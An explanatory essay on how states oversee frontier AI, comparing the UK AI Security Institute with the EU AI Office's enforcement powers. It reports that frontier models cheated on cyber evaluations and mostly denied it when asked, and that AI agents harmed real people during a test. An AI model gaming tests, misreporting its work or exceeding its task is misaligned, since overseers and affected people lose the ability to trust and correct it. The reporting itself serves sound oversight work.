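# National research capacity and the public oversight of advanced AI

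## What a state needs in order to oversee advanced AI

In public oversight of advanced AI, a state finds out what the most capable AI systems can do, judges what this means for the public, and acts on that judgement. Aviation and medicine offer precedents, but AI is harder to oversee because a few private companies have most of the systems, experts and computing power, and because the systems change within months. Governments began setting up bodies to do this work in 2023, and they still disagree about which part of the state should be responsible for it.

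A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as of December 2026. *Frontier developers* are the companies that train these models. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. One common kind uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called "The Last Ones", which involves a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

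A country's *research base* is its AI researchers, universities, laboratories, companies and computing power. *Oversight capacity* is the state's own ability to notice, measure and interpret what advanced AI can do, decide on a response and enforce it. A country can have a large research base but little oversight capacity. If its best researchers all work for companies, for example, the government may be unable to check those companies' claims.

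A *state evaluator* is a public body that tests frontier models, whether or not it has legal powers. The best-known example is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the UK's science and technology ministry. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not attempt to set mandatory requirements for developers. A *regulator* can require, forbid or penalise conduct under a law. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is both. According to the OECD.AI essay *AI Safety Institutes*, it has the same testing duties as AI safety institutes and can also demand information from developers and apply sanctions.

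### The four inputs

To oversee advanced AI, a state needs people, computing power, access to models and methods of testing. The people must be able to build a test and tell a real result from one caused by the test's design. Companies want to hire the same people, and UK AISI opened an office in San Francisco to be near them.

A state needs computing power to test AI models, even if it trains none. A model working on a long task reasons and issues commands in tokens, which are fragments of text, and generating each token takes computation. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computation available brought roughly the same further gain in performance, and the researchers saw no plateau. An evaluator's computing budget therefore affects its findings.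 In one series of tests, UK AISI allows a model only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, and accepts that this understates what frontier models can do. In another test, The Last Ones, the limit is 100 million. An evaluator that could afford only the smaller budget would underestimate what a model could do for a well-funded attacker.

Evaluators can have different degrees of access to a model. They may only be able to send questions to the finished product (black-box access), or they may be able to inspect the model's inner workings (white-box access). They may see the model before or after the developer has tuned its behaviour. Countries without frontier developers also face the risk of losing access altogether. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats the terms on which others can withdraw frontier models as a current security question, and argues that a dependent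 state cannot train such models independently. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a hedge because no foreign government can switch them off, but users can remove their safeguards.

A state also needs a secure place to use its testing methods. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents, models that act through software tools instead of only answering questions, had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. The institute had staff, computing power and access to models, but it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, which were also the most important, because it lacked a secure laboratory. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes made before the institute resumed most of its work around the start of October: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as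 they run, and a reassessment of how it designs them.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts a country's readiness into six dimensions, one of which is technical safety and evaluation. Most of the others, such as coordination between agencies, incident response and accountability, concern what happens to a finding after someone makes it.

### One claim, five steps

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. To act on this claim, the state has to notice it, test whether it is true, interpret the results, decide on a response and enforce the decision.

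| Step | What the state must know | What it must own | What law or agreement must let it do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Who is training frontier models, and what they claim about them | A team that follows research and releases | Receive notice before release | Officials learn of the model from the press, or from an attack |
| Measure | How novices attack, and where they get stuck | Testers, computing power, a sealed test network | Use the model early, with its safeguards on and off | The developer's word is the only evidence |
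| Interpret | What the test left out, and what has changed since | Specialists in both AI and cyber defence | Combine test results with secret threat information | A sound result leads to a wrong conclusion |
| Decide | The cost of acting and the cost of waiting | A named decision-maker with thresholds settled beforehand | Put the finding before someone who can act | The finding stays in a report |
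| Enforce | Whether the developer has complied | Inspectors who understand how developers work | Demand records, delay a release, impose penalties | The decision amounts to a request |

A state needs to monitor AI models both before and after their release. UK AISI warns that risks now emerge while a model is still in development, so a state that monitors only released models will detect them too late. It also has to track the open-weight models that catch up with closed ones. AISI found that leading open-weight models perform like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier on cyber tasks, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A state that finds a dangerous capability in a closed model may have about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar capability.

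The measurement in the example closely resembles a real study. UK AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial with 157 participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half had AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. All participants attempted attack chains, which are sequences of tasks that lead from the first intrusion to the final goal. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, and the differences were generally not statistically significant.

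If a developer had quoted that result to support its claim, the evidence would still have been weak. A trial of 157 people, split into two groups and again by skill, can easily miss a real effect of 18 points, so a non-significant result is far from proof that the models gave no help. The models' refusals also held people back. Half of those with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of that half needed three or more follow-up attempts. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards.

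Aguirre and colleagues published their trial of 2025 chatbots on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs its own commands, had solved every one of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than 20 dollars in total. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. The trial was not wrong about those chatbots, but it was out of date, and an official who knew only its headline would have used it to reassure a minister. The second study also has gaps. The researchers gave the prompts themselves, so its conclusion about novices requires a small inference, and nobody was defending the target systems.

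Scores can also mislead when models cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models UK AISI examined cheated on cyber tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. A pass may therefore reflect a shortcut rather than the skill the task was supposed to test. Results also depend on whether a model's safeguards are on. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models solved the institute's hardest range to date, a well-defended network designed with no deliberate way in, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, but not what they will do for an ordinary customer. In the example, the developer's phrase "cannot help a novice" could mean that the model lacks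 the skill or that the product refuses to use it, and the second claim holds only if the safeguards work.

A state also needs someone to decide how to act on research findings. In the UK in late 2026, findings reached decision-makers directly. UK AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is dated 29 November, and the Prime Minister's office published it the next day. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the country's cyber-defence agency, issued advice based on the Zero Energy result. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) presents progress in frontier models as a change in the risks every organisation faces, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that the agency urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Such advice helps defenders but doesn't require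 developers to do anything.

The difficulty at this step is deciding when to act. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) addresses what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* called the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may lock in a poor measure, but waiting may leave people exposed to harm. The balance can shift quickly, as it did in the RAND studies, where the evidence favoured waiting in May and acting in June. Xavier proposes agreeing on "if-then" triggers in advance. For example, ministers might agree that if an agent completes such attacks on a layperson's prompts, independent reviewers must examine the safeguards before release. This saves time, provided the test behind the trigger is still up to date.

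The body's legal form matters most at the last step. The EU AI Office could demand the developer's records and impose penalties, whereas UK AISI could publish its results and try to persuade the developer. Neither could do much about a model already released with open weights, because the developer cannot control the copies either.

### Two papers behind the idea

The case for governments measuring AI themselves predates all of the institutes. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed permanent public infrastructure to do it. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark was at the developer Anthropic. Their examples, typical of the time, were facial recognition, deepfakes, biased image classifiers, and recommendation systems that radicalise their users. Companies were deploying such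 systems faster than governments could learn about them, and officials relied on occasional meetings of experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow and haphazard.

Whittlestone and Clark defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a question, and monitoring as repeating the measurement so that changes become visible. One precedent they drew on was a 2019 study by NIST, the US standards agency, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results, with the core of the work done inside government. The findings would then fit the decisions officials face, the state would gain people who could advise other departments, and it could reuse its tools without depending on contractors. Outsiders could do part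 of the work if government set the objectives and kept the core data.

They warned that a government might fund a measurement body with no link to the people who make decisions, and recommended starting with small pilot projects, each for an official with a clear need. They also predicted that if governments did nothing, the result would be unpleasant surprises, hurried and ill-informed laws, and measurement schemes that companies fund to suit their own interests. They asked only for the company information an ordinary customer could get. That is no longer enough, because UK AISI switched off a frontier model's safeguards for Zero Energy, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

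Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined whether anyone knew how to carry out the rules that governments were writing. They compared the requirements in policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the state of research. The EU's AI Act required developers of the largest models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, but for many risks no evaluation existed. The EU and the US both wanted to be notified of very large training runs, but no method could verify that someone was conducting one. Chinese rules required providers to stop "negative information", which no technique could guarantee. The researchers warned that badly designed rules could burden research and favour large companies without making anything safer.

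The other half of their argument was that a government needs technical experts to set priorities, turn them into requirements that someone can check, and enforce them. As a warning, they cited the Boeing 737 crashes. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand the flight-control software involved, and the regulator classed it as low-risk and did not scrutinise it more closely. They noted from figures published in 2017 that under 1 per cent of new AI PhDs in the US went into government. They thought hiring outside help would not solve the problem, because qualified auditors were also scarce and standards bodies rely on experts from the industry concerned. That reliance invites *capture*, the bending of a public body's judgement toward the interests of those it oversees. They also thought expertise was not enough, since many choices about AI depend on values that no test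 can settle.

Within months, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) followed with a research agenda that set out the unsolved problems. It divided the field into assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation and the monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, and *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) still uses that division. The RAND trial and the Zero Energy range, both newer than the two 2024 papers, have narrowed the gap in methods, at least for cyberattacks.

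### From a taskforce to a network

- **2023.** In April the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The US announced an institute of its own at the same time. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's first evaluations to that month.
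- **2024.** Japan, Canada and Singapore set up institutes, and the EU created its AI Office. At the Seoul summit in May, ten countries and the EU announced an international network.
- **2025.** The UK institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in February. In June the US institute, a unit of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By December the network had dropped "safety" too: the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.
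- **2026.** Germany decided on 8 June to establish an institute, whose scope Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, describe as unsettled. In July AISI (2026) counted ten members of the network: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. By October the US centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

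### Where the capacity should sit

People disagree about how to design public AI bodies, even when they give them similar names. Supporters of a research institute without regulatory powers, like the UK's, expect companies to give scientists access to their models more readily if those scientists cannot punish them. Such an institute depends on others to make decisions and enforce them. The EU has instead put technical staff inside a regulator, so that the people who evaluate models work alongside those who can compel companies to act. Others would put the security agencies and the head of government in charge, because they have secret information about threats and can act quickly. Still others would rather build on national laboratories and sector regulators than create a new body.

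The remaining view favours private auditors licensed by the government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that the private sector should have primary responsibility for audits because most governments struggle to build and retain enough expertise and to keep up with the industry. Whittlestone and Clark's prediction that private measurement would serve private interests counts against this proposal, as does the shortage of auditors that Reuel, Soder and colleagues described.

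Evidence can inform much of the disagreement about what a state needs in order to oversee advanced AI. One question is whether a country needs a leading AI industry of its own or can manage with access to other countries' models. Another is whether governments can hire, pay and equip enough experts. Evaluators also need access to the models they test, and it is unclear whether trust or law secures it better. They have to stay independent of the companies that make those models and of the ministers who fund the evaluations. Even a state that met all these needs would have to ask whether its technical findings change any public decision.

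## A research institute without regulatory powers

The UK set up its AI institute in November 2023 to test frontier models, but ministers gave it no authority over the companies that make them. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the government presented to Parliament, says the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". The institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a release. Developers would decide what to release, subject to any bans ministers imposed.

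Much of the case for this design is that developers may share more with an institute that cannot penalize them. A developer that gives a regulator an unreleased model may also be giving it evidence for a fine, so its lawyers have reason to limit what the testers see. A research institute that finds the same flaw can only report it, and the developer gets a test that it might not have been able to run alone. The UK government argued that only governments can evaluate some national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. It also hoped the institute could act as a trusted intermediary between rival developers, since competition law and intellectual property concerns limit what they can tell each other.

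Developers have cooperated with the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs who want new laws nevertheless attribute the institute's work to voluntary cooperation and its access to talent. The UK has never made a legally backed request for a model, so British experience cannot show whether developers would have shared less with a regulator.

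Supporters also expect scientists to prefer research to enforcement. The AI Security Institute describes itself as "like a startup in the government", with the authority of the state and the agility of a private company. Its researchers publish papers and build tools, while a regulator's technical staff must also prepare cases that will survive an appeal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute has brought top technical people into government for less than companies pay. Freedom from enforcement work may have helped attract them, but so may the chance to study models that nobody outside the developer has seen.

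Finally, ministers reasoned that they had to understand advanced AI before they could write good rules for it. In 2023 most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and no outsider could verify the results. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the institute as a way to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

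Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, found a precedent in the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children who worked in mills, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors. Narayan concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as laws. But the example is a poor fit for his institute, because the inspectors had a law to enforce.

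### Capacity before restrictive rules

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, make a more general argument for building expertise first. They begin with five assumptions about transformative AI, by which they mean AI that could change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did:

- It may well arrive within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible governance.
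- Nobody yet knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
- It will eventually need some governance, because it has military as well as civilian uses.
- Governments need a long time to build institutions that can govern it well.

Winter and Bullock reject leaving the matter to the market. Companies have good reasons to avoid a catastrophe, but competition pushes them to hurry, and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. They also reject strict precautionary rules, which could drive development to countries with less oversight and delay the benefits. They add that it is hard to decide what the rules should forbid when you are unsure what the risks are.

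Winter and Bullock's alternative is for governments to prepare to regulate. A government would build strong institutions, give them flexible powers and make sure they receive the information they need, but would hold back restrictive rules until they were clearly necessary. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Winter and Bullock think the stakes justify almost any spending that even slightly improves the odds of a good outcome.

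This supports only half of the British design. Winter and Bullock want governments to have expert testers, which the UK has. They also want reporting requirements for developers, protection for whistleblowers, and mandatory as well as voluntary testing, and UK AISI cannot impose any of these. Their fifth assumption applies to legal powers as much as to expertise, since a government that waits for a crisis to seek powers still has to draft a bill and get it through Parliament. By their reasoning, a state would do better to legislate for these powers early and leave them unused.

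They also leave open who decides when regulation has become necessary. Without an agreed threshold, each new finding can become a reason for more research. The "if-then" triggers that Xavier proposed would help because ministers would have to decide in advance what evidence would make them act.

### What the institute does

The institute's founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions, set by ministers, were to evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between government, companies, academics and the public. It also housed the secretariat for an international review of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

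The institute now has more than 100 technical staff and divides its research by type of risk. Cyber misuse researchers study how much AI helps attackers, and safeguards researchers study how well a product's protections stop them. Alignment researchers study whether systems behave as their makers intend. Control researchers start from the possibility that they won't, and look for ways to oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned. Others study whether models can conduct AI research or copy themselves without human help, how AI could influence people's views, and how society can withstand AI's spread through critical sectors.

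Testing reveals problems but doesn't fix them, so the AI Security Institute also funds work on solutions. It says its grants to outside researchers total more than £15 million. Grants let it involve people who would never join the civil service and support research on questions that companies neglect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should not expand this funding. They warn that turning it into a research funder could easily overstretch its technical staff, who are its most valuable asset.

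The AI Security Institute's most widely used product is probably Inspect, a software framework for writing and running evaluations. The institute made Inspect open source in the months before the Seoul summit of May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. To build a test in Inspect, an evaluator supplies a set of problems, usually with target answers, and a "solver", the procedure the model follows to attempt them. The solver can be a single prompt, or it can let the model use software tools over many steps. A "scorer" then marks the result. Evaluators can run the same test on models from different developers, and Inspect keeps a log of each attempt so another team can check whether the model really solved the problem.

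Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the US. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to become the industry standard. That would lower costs for new testing firms and favour British ones, whose recruits would already know the software. UK AISI cannot order a company to test its models in a particular way, but it can use Inspect to make one way cheaper and more familiar. Inspect would remain useful even if the institute lost its early access to models.

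Other bodies can also turn UK AISI's findings into obligations. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the government would consider stronger protections for autonomous AI in the Cyber Assessment Framework, a forthcoming statutory code of practice, and technical guidance from the NCSC. The institute would supply evidence and expertise for all three. This is the separation the institute's supporters want, in which researchers establish the facts and another body imposes the duty. Its weakness is that the duties in the government's cyber bill, as Narayan described them, fall on organisations that run critical services such as hospitals and energy networks. These organisations can secure their own systems but cannot make a developer change a model.

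### A new name and a new department

Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

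In a statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle presented these as the priorities the team had always had (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He said its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. His claim about bias conflicts with the 2023 founding paper, in which ministers made "societal impacts" one of four early priorities for evaluation and listed under it biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy.

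Under its new name, the institute would begin working with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the national security community, and a new criminal misuse team would carry out research with the Home Office. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, criticised the defence partnership in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* as a sign that the government was turning to using frontier AI within the security apparatus. The group argued that such systems have cyber vulnerabilities and can themselves threaten national security.

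Kyle replied that other parts of government dealt with bias, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The institute's research also remains broader than its name suggests, and still covers loss of control, influence on people's views and the resilience of society. There is a good case for specialising in security, where the state holds secret information that no university has. But UK AISI sees models before their release, unlike most academics who study discrimination. If the institute doesn't look for bias at that stage, outsiders may find it only after the public has started using the product.

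The second change came on 22 July 2026, when the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also announced an AI Taskforce to lead overall AI strategy and look for opportunities for growth and for changes to public services. The Cabinet Office took charge of AI adoption across the civil service.

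The institute gained more direct access to decision-makers. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, wrote that the Taskforce reported directly to the Prime Minister and that Lord Vallance chaired it. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, previously the institute's chief technology officer, had become its vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser in September. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, addressed their November letter to Burnham himself.

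The institute also gained colleagues whose job is to get more AI into use. By October the government had run two pilots in which AI helped to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme. A department that depends on frontier models in this way needs honest test results more than most, but it also has more to lose if the models are found to be unsafe.

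### What the first institutes had in common

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British institute with those of the US and Japan. It described all three as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Evaluations were central to their work, and their three functions were research, standards and international cooperation. The EU AI Office was not part of this group because it can impose penalties.

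Two years later, the description still fits much of what UK AISI does. It is still a technical body inside government that builds its work around evaluations, and it has no power to require or forbid anything. Standards may become a larger part of its role, because Narayan wants the institute to help shape international agreement on them during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027.

The shared safety mandate has become less clear, and neither the British nor the American body still has "safety" in its name. Cooperation has also come under strain. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute went 17 days without access. Araujo, Fort and Guest had treated cooperation as one of the functions that supported testing, but here one founding government's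 request interrupted the other's tests.

They also recorded two criticisms of the model, that the institutes specialised too narrowly and that they might duplicate the work of existing bodies. The British changes of 2025 strengthened the first criticism. Closer work with the NCSC and the Home Office could reduce duplication, but it also makes it harder to separate the institute's job from theirs.

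### An institute that ministers can remake

UK AISI has no founding statute, so Kyle could announce its new name at a conference in Germany and send Parliament a written statement ten days later, and Burnham could move it as one item in a wider reorganisation. A future minister could narrow its research again or close it in the same way.

Supporters can reply that this flexibility has been useful. The government set up an institute about seven months after announcing its first taskforce, far sooner than it could have passed a law. A statute written in 2023 might have fixed that year's priorities, before AI agents were a serious concern. A statute also would not guarantee independence, since ministers usually control the budgets of statutory bodies and appoint their leaders.

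These replies are better reasons for starting without a statute than for remaining without one. Parliament could define the institute's purpose in law and require it to publish its findings without giving it the power to fine anyone. Companies would have no more reason to fear the institute than they do now, and its scientists would still be doing research, so the main arguments against enforcement powers do not apply to a statute of this kind.

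ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Parliament to turn the institute into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. But if the same organisation tested AI systems and punished developers, developers might share less with it, and its researchers would spend some of their time on enforcement.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of any power to obtain models, require incident reports or halt a release. It concluded that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor any action when the institute's assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's. Such a disagreement would be the hardest test of the British design, because the institute could be right that a model is dangerous and still be unable to stop its release. The committee wanted the government, rather than scientists, to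 decide which risks society should accept, informed by research and accountable to Parliament. Under that arrangement the institute could do only research, provided another body had the power to act on it.

British powers would also have limits. The committee noted that firms based in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The 17-day interruption resulted from an American government request, and a British law would have left developers facing conflicting demands from the two governments.

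### The statute that ministers promised

In January 2025 the UK government proposed putting the institute on a statutory footing, but it had still not done so by mid-November 2026. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the official response to a review by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, set out the government's intention "to establish AISI as a statutory body" and to consult on legislation about the most powerful models. It gave spring 2025 as the date for the government's response to that recommendation. An earlier plan, described in eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, would have used an AI bill to put the institute at arm's length from government.

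By the summer, ministers had stopped repeating the promise. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would receive statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd gave a similar answer in the Lords in October when asked about binding regulatory functions. Both answers, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), dealt with AI products in use, whereas UK AISI mainly works on models before their release. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* found merit in relying on existing regulators, but noted that many lack the resources, powers and technical expertise for AI.

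Pressure for a law grew in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents attacked government systems abroad. Narayan responded that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Breese also quoted John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought this was overstated because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit but probably commits no crime. On 12 October, however, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

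A week later the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presented it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent their recurrence, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it much more broadly. Smith wrote that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems and impose sanctions if it refused to comply.

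Smith objected to the lack of parliamentary scrutiny and to the risk of losing access to foreign models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. Those figures cover products for customers, and the British delays happened without any frontier AI law, so the figures are weak evidence of whether developers would refuse to let the state test their models.

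As Smith reads it, the amendment would give ministers some of the powers that UK AISI lacks but would not change the institute's own status. On 17 November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described the institute as relying on developers' goodwill, and the next day the committee's report still listed the missing power to obtain models as a gap. By early December, Burnham was focusing on an international agreement. Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham had promised to push for major safeguards before the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

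## A regulator with its own technical staff

The EU AI Office has the powers that UK AISI lacks. Its technical staff work for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to demand documents and answers from a developer, test its models, order changes and fine the company.

The first argument for this arrangement is that voluntary access is unreliable. A company that admits testers voluntarily can stop doing so for its own reasons or because another government asks, as happened when UK AISI lost access for 17 days. The developer that most needs outside scrutiny may also decline it, and a research institute can do little about a refusal except publicise it.

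Legal power also determines what happens after a test. UK AISI can only report that a model's safeguards fail, and nobody has to act on that finding, however good the science. A regulator can use the same result as evidence for an order. Most disputes would probably be settled without one, because companies would know that the regulator could issue an order if they refused to make a change.

Regulators with power but no expertise also run into problems, as in the Boeing case that Reuel, Soder and colleagues described. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that a US blueprint for compulsory assessment will bind developers only as far as the responsible agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A regulator with its own specialists can tell whether a document answers the question and does not have to persuade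 a separate agency that a test result is serious.

### From a letter to a fine

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, follow copyright rules and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

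In the earlier example, a developer announces that its model cannot help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. The AI Office could investigate that claim in four steps.

**Documents (Article 91).** The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. The Commission can then request the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for their answers. In the example, officials would ask how the developer tested novices and whether the model's safeguards were on.

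If the documents do not settle the matter, Article 92 allows the Office to test the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may ask for access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. That wording probably covers a version without safeguards.

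Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. A developer may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can impose fines for breaking the Act's rules, withholding information or access, or ignoring a required measure. The rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has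 its headquarters (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91* gives AI developers the same protections that companies have under the EU's general product-safety rules. Those rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against its product, although the authority can act sooner if safety is at stake. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

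A developer must notify the Commission when it knows that it is building a model with systemic risk, but none of these steps requires it to get approval before release. In the example, the product could already be on sale while officials were waiting for the first reply.

### Where cases come from and who does the testing

The AI Office can open a case on its own initiative, but the Act also gives outsiders ways to start one. The most unusual is through the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts whom the Commission selects. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The alert must include the facts, the panel's reasons, and a contact point for the developer. The Commission may then investigate, after informing the AI Board.

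An alert does more than a published paper would, because it delivers a reasoned warning from independent scientists directly to the Commission, which can act on it but does not have to. The experts cannot question companies themselves. If they lack evidence, they can ask the Commission to request it for them. Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* reproduces the panel's rule on these requests.

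Companies that build products on someone else's model are another source of cases. They depend on the original developer for information and may be the first to notice that its documentation is wrong. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets them report suspected breaches. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

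The Office can also have people outside its own staff test models. Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, with separate contracts for areas such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and one for software to test AI agents. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, also provides researchers. It has studied how benchmarks can help identify systemic risks, and it already analyses the algorithms of large online platforms to help enforce a different EU law.

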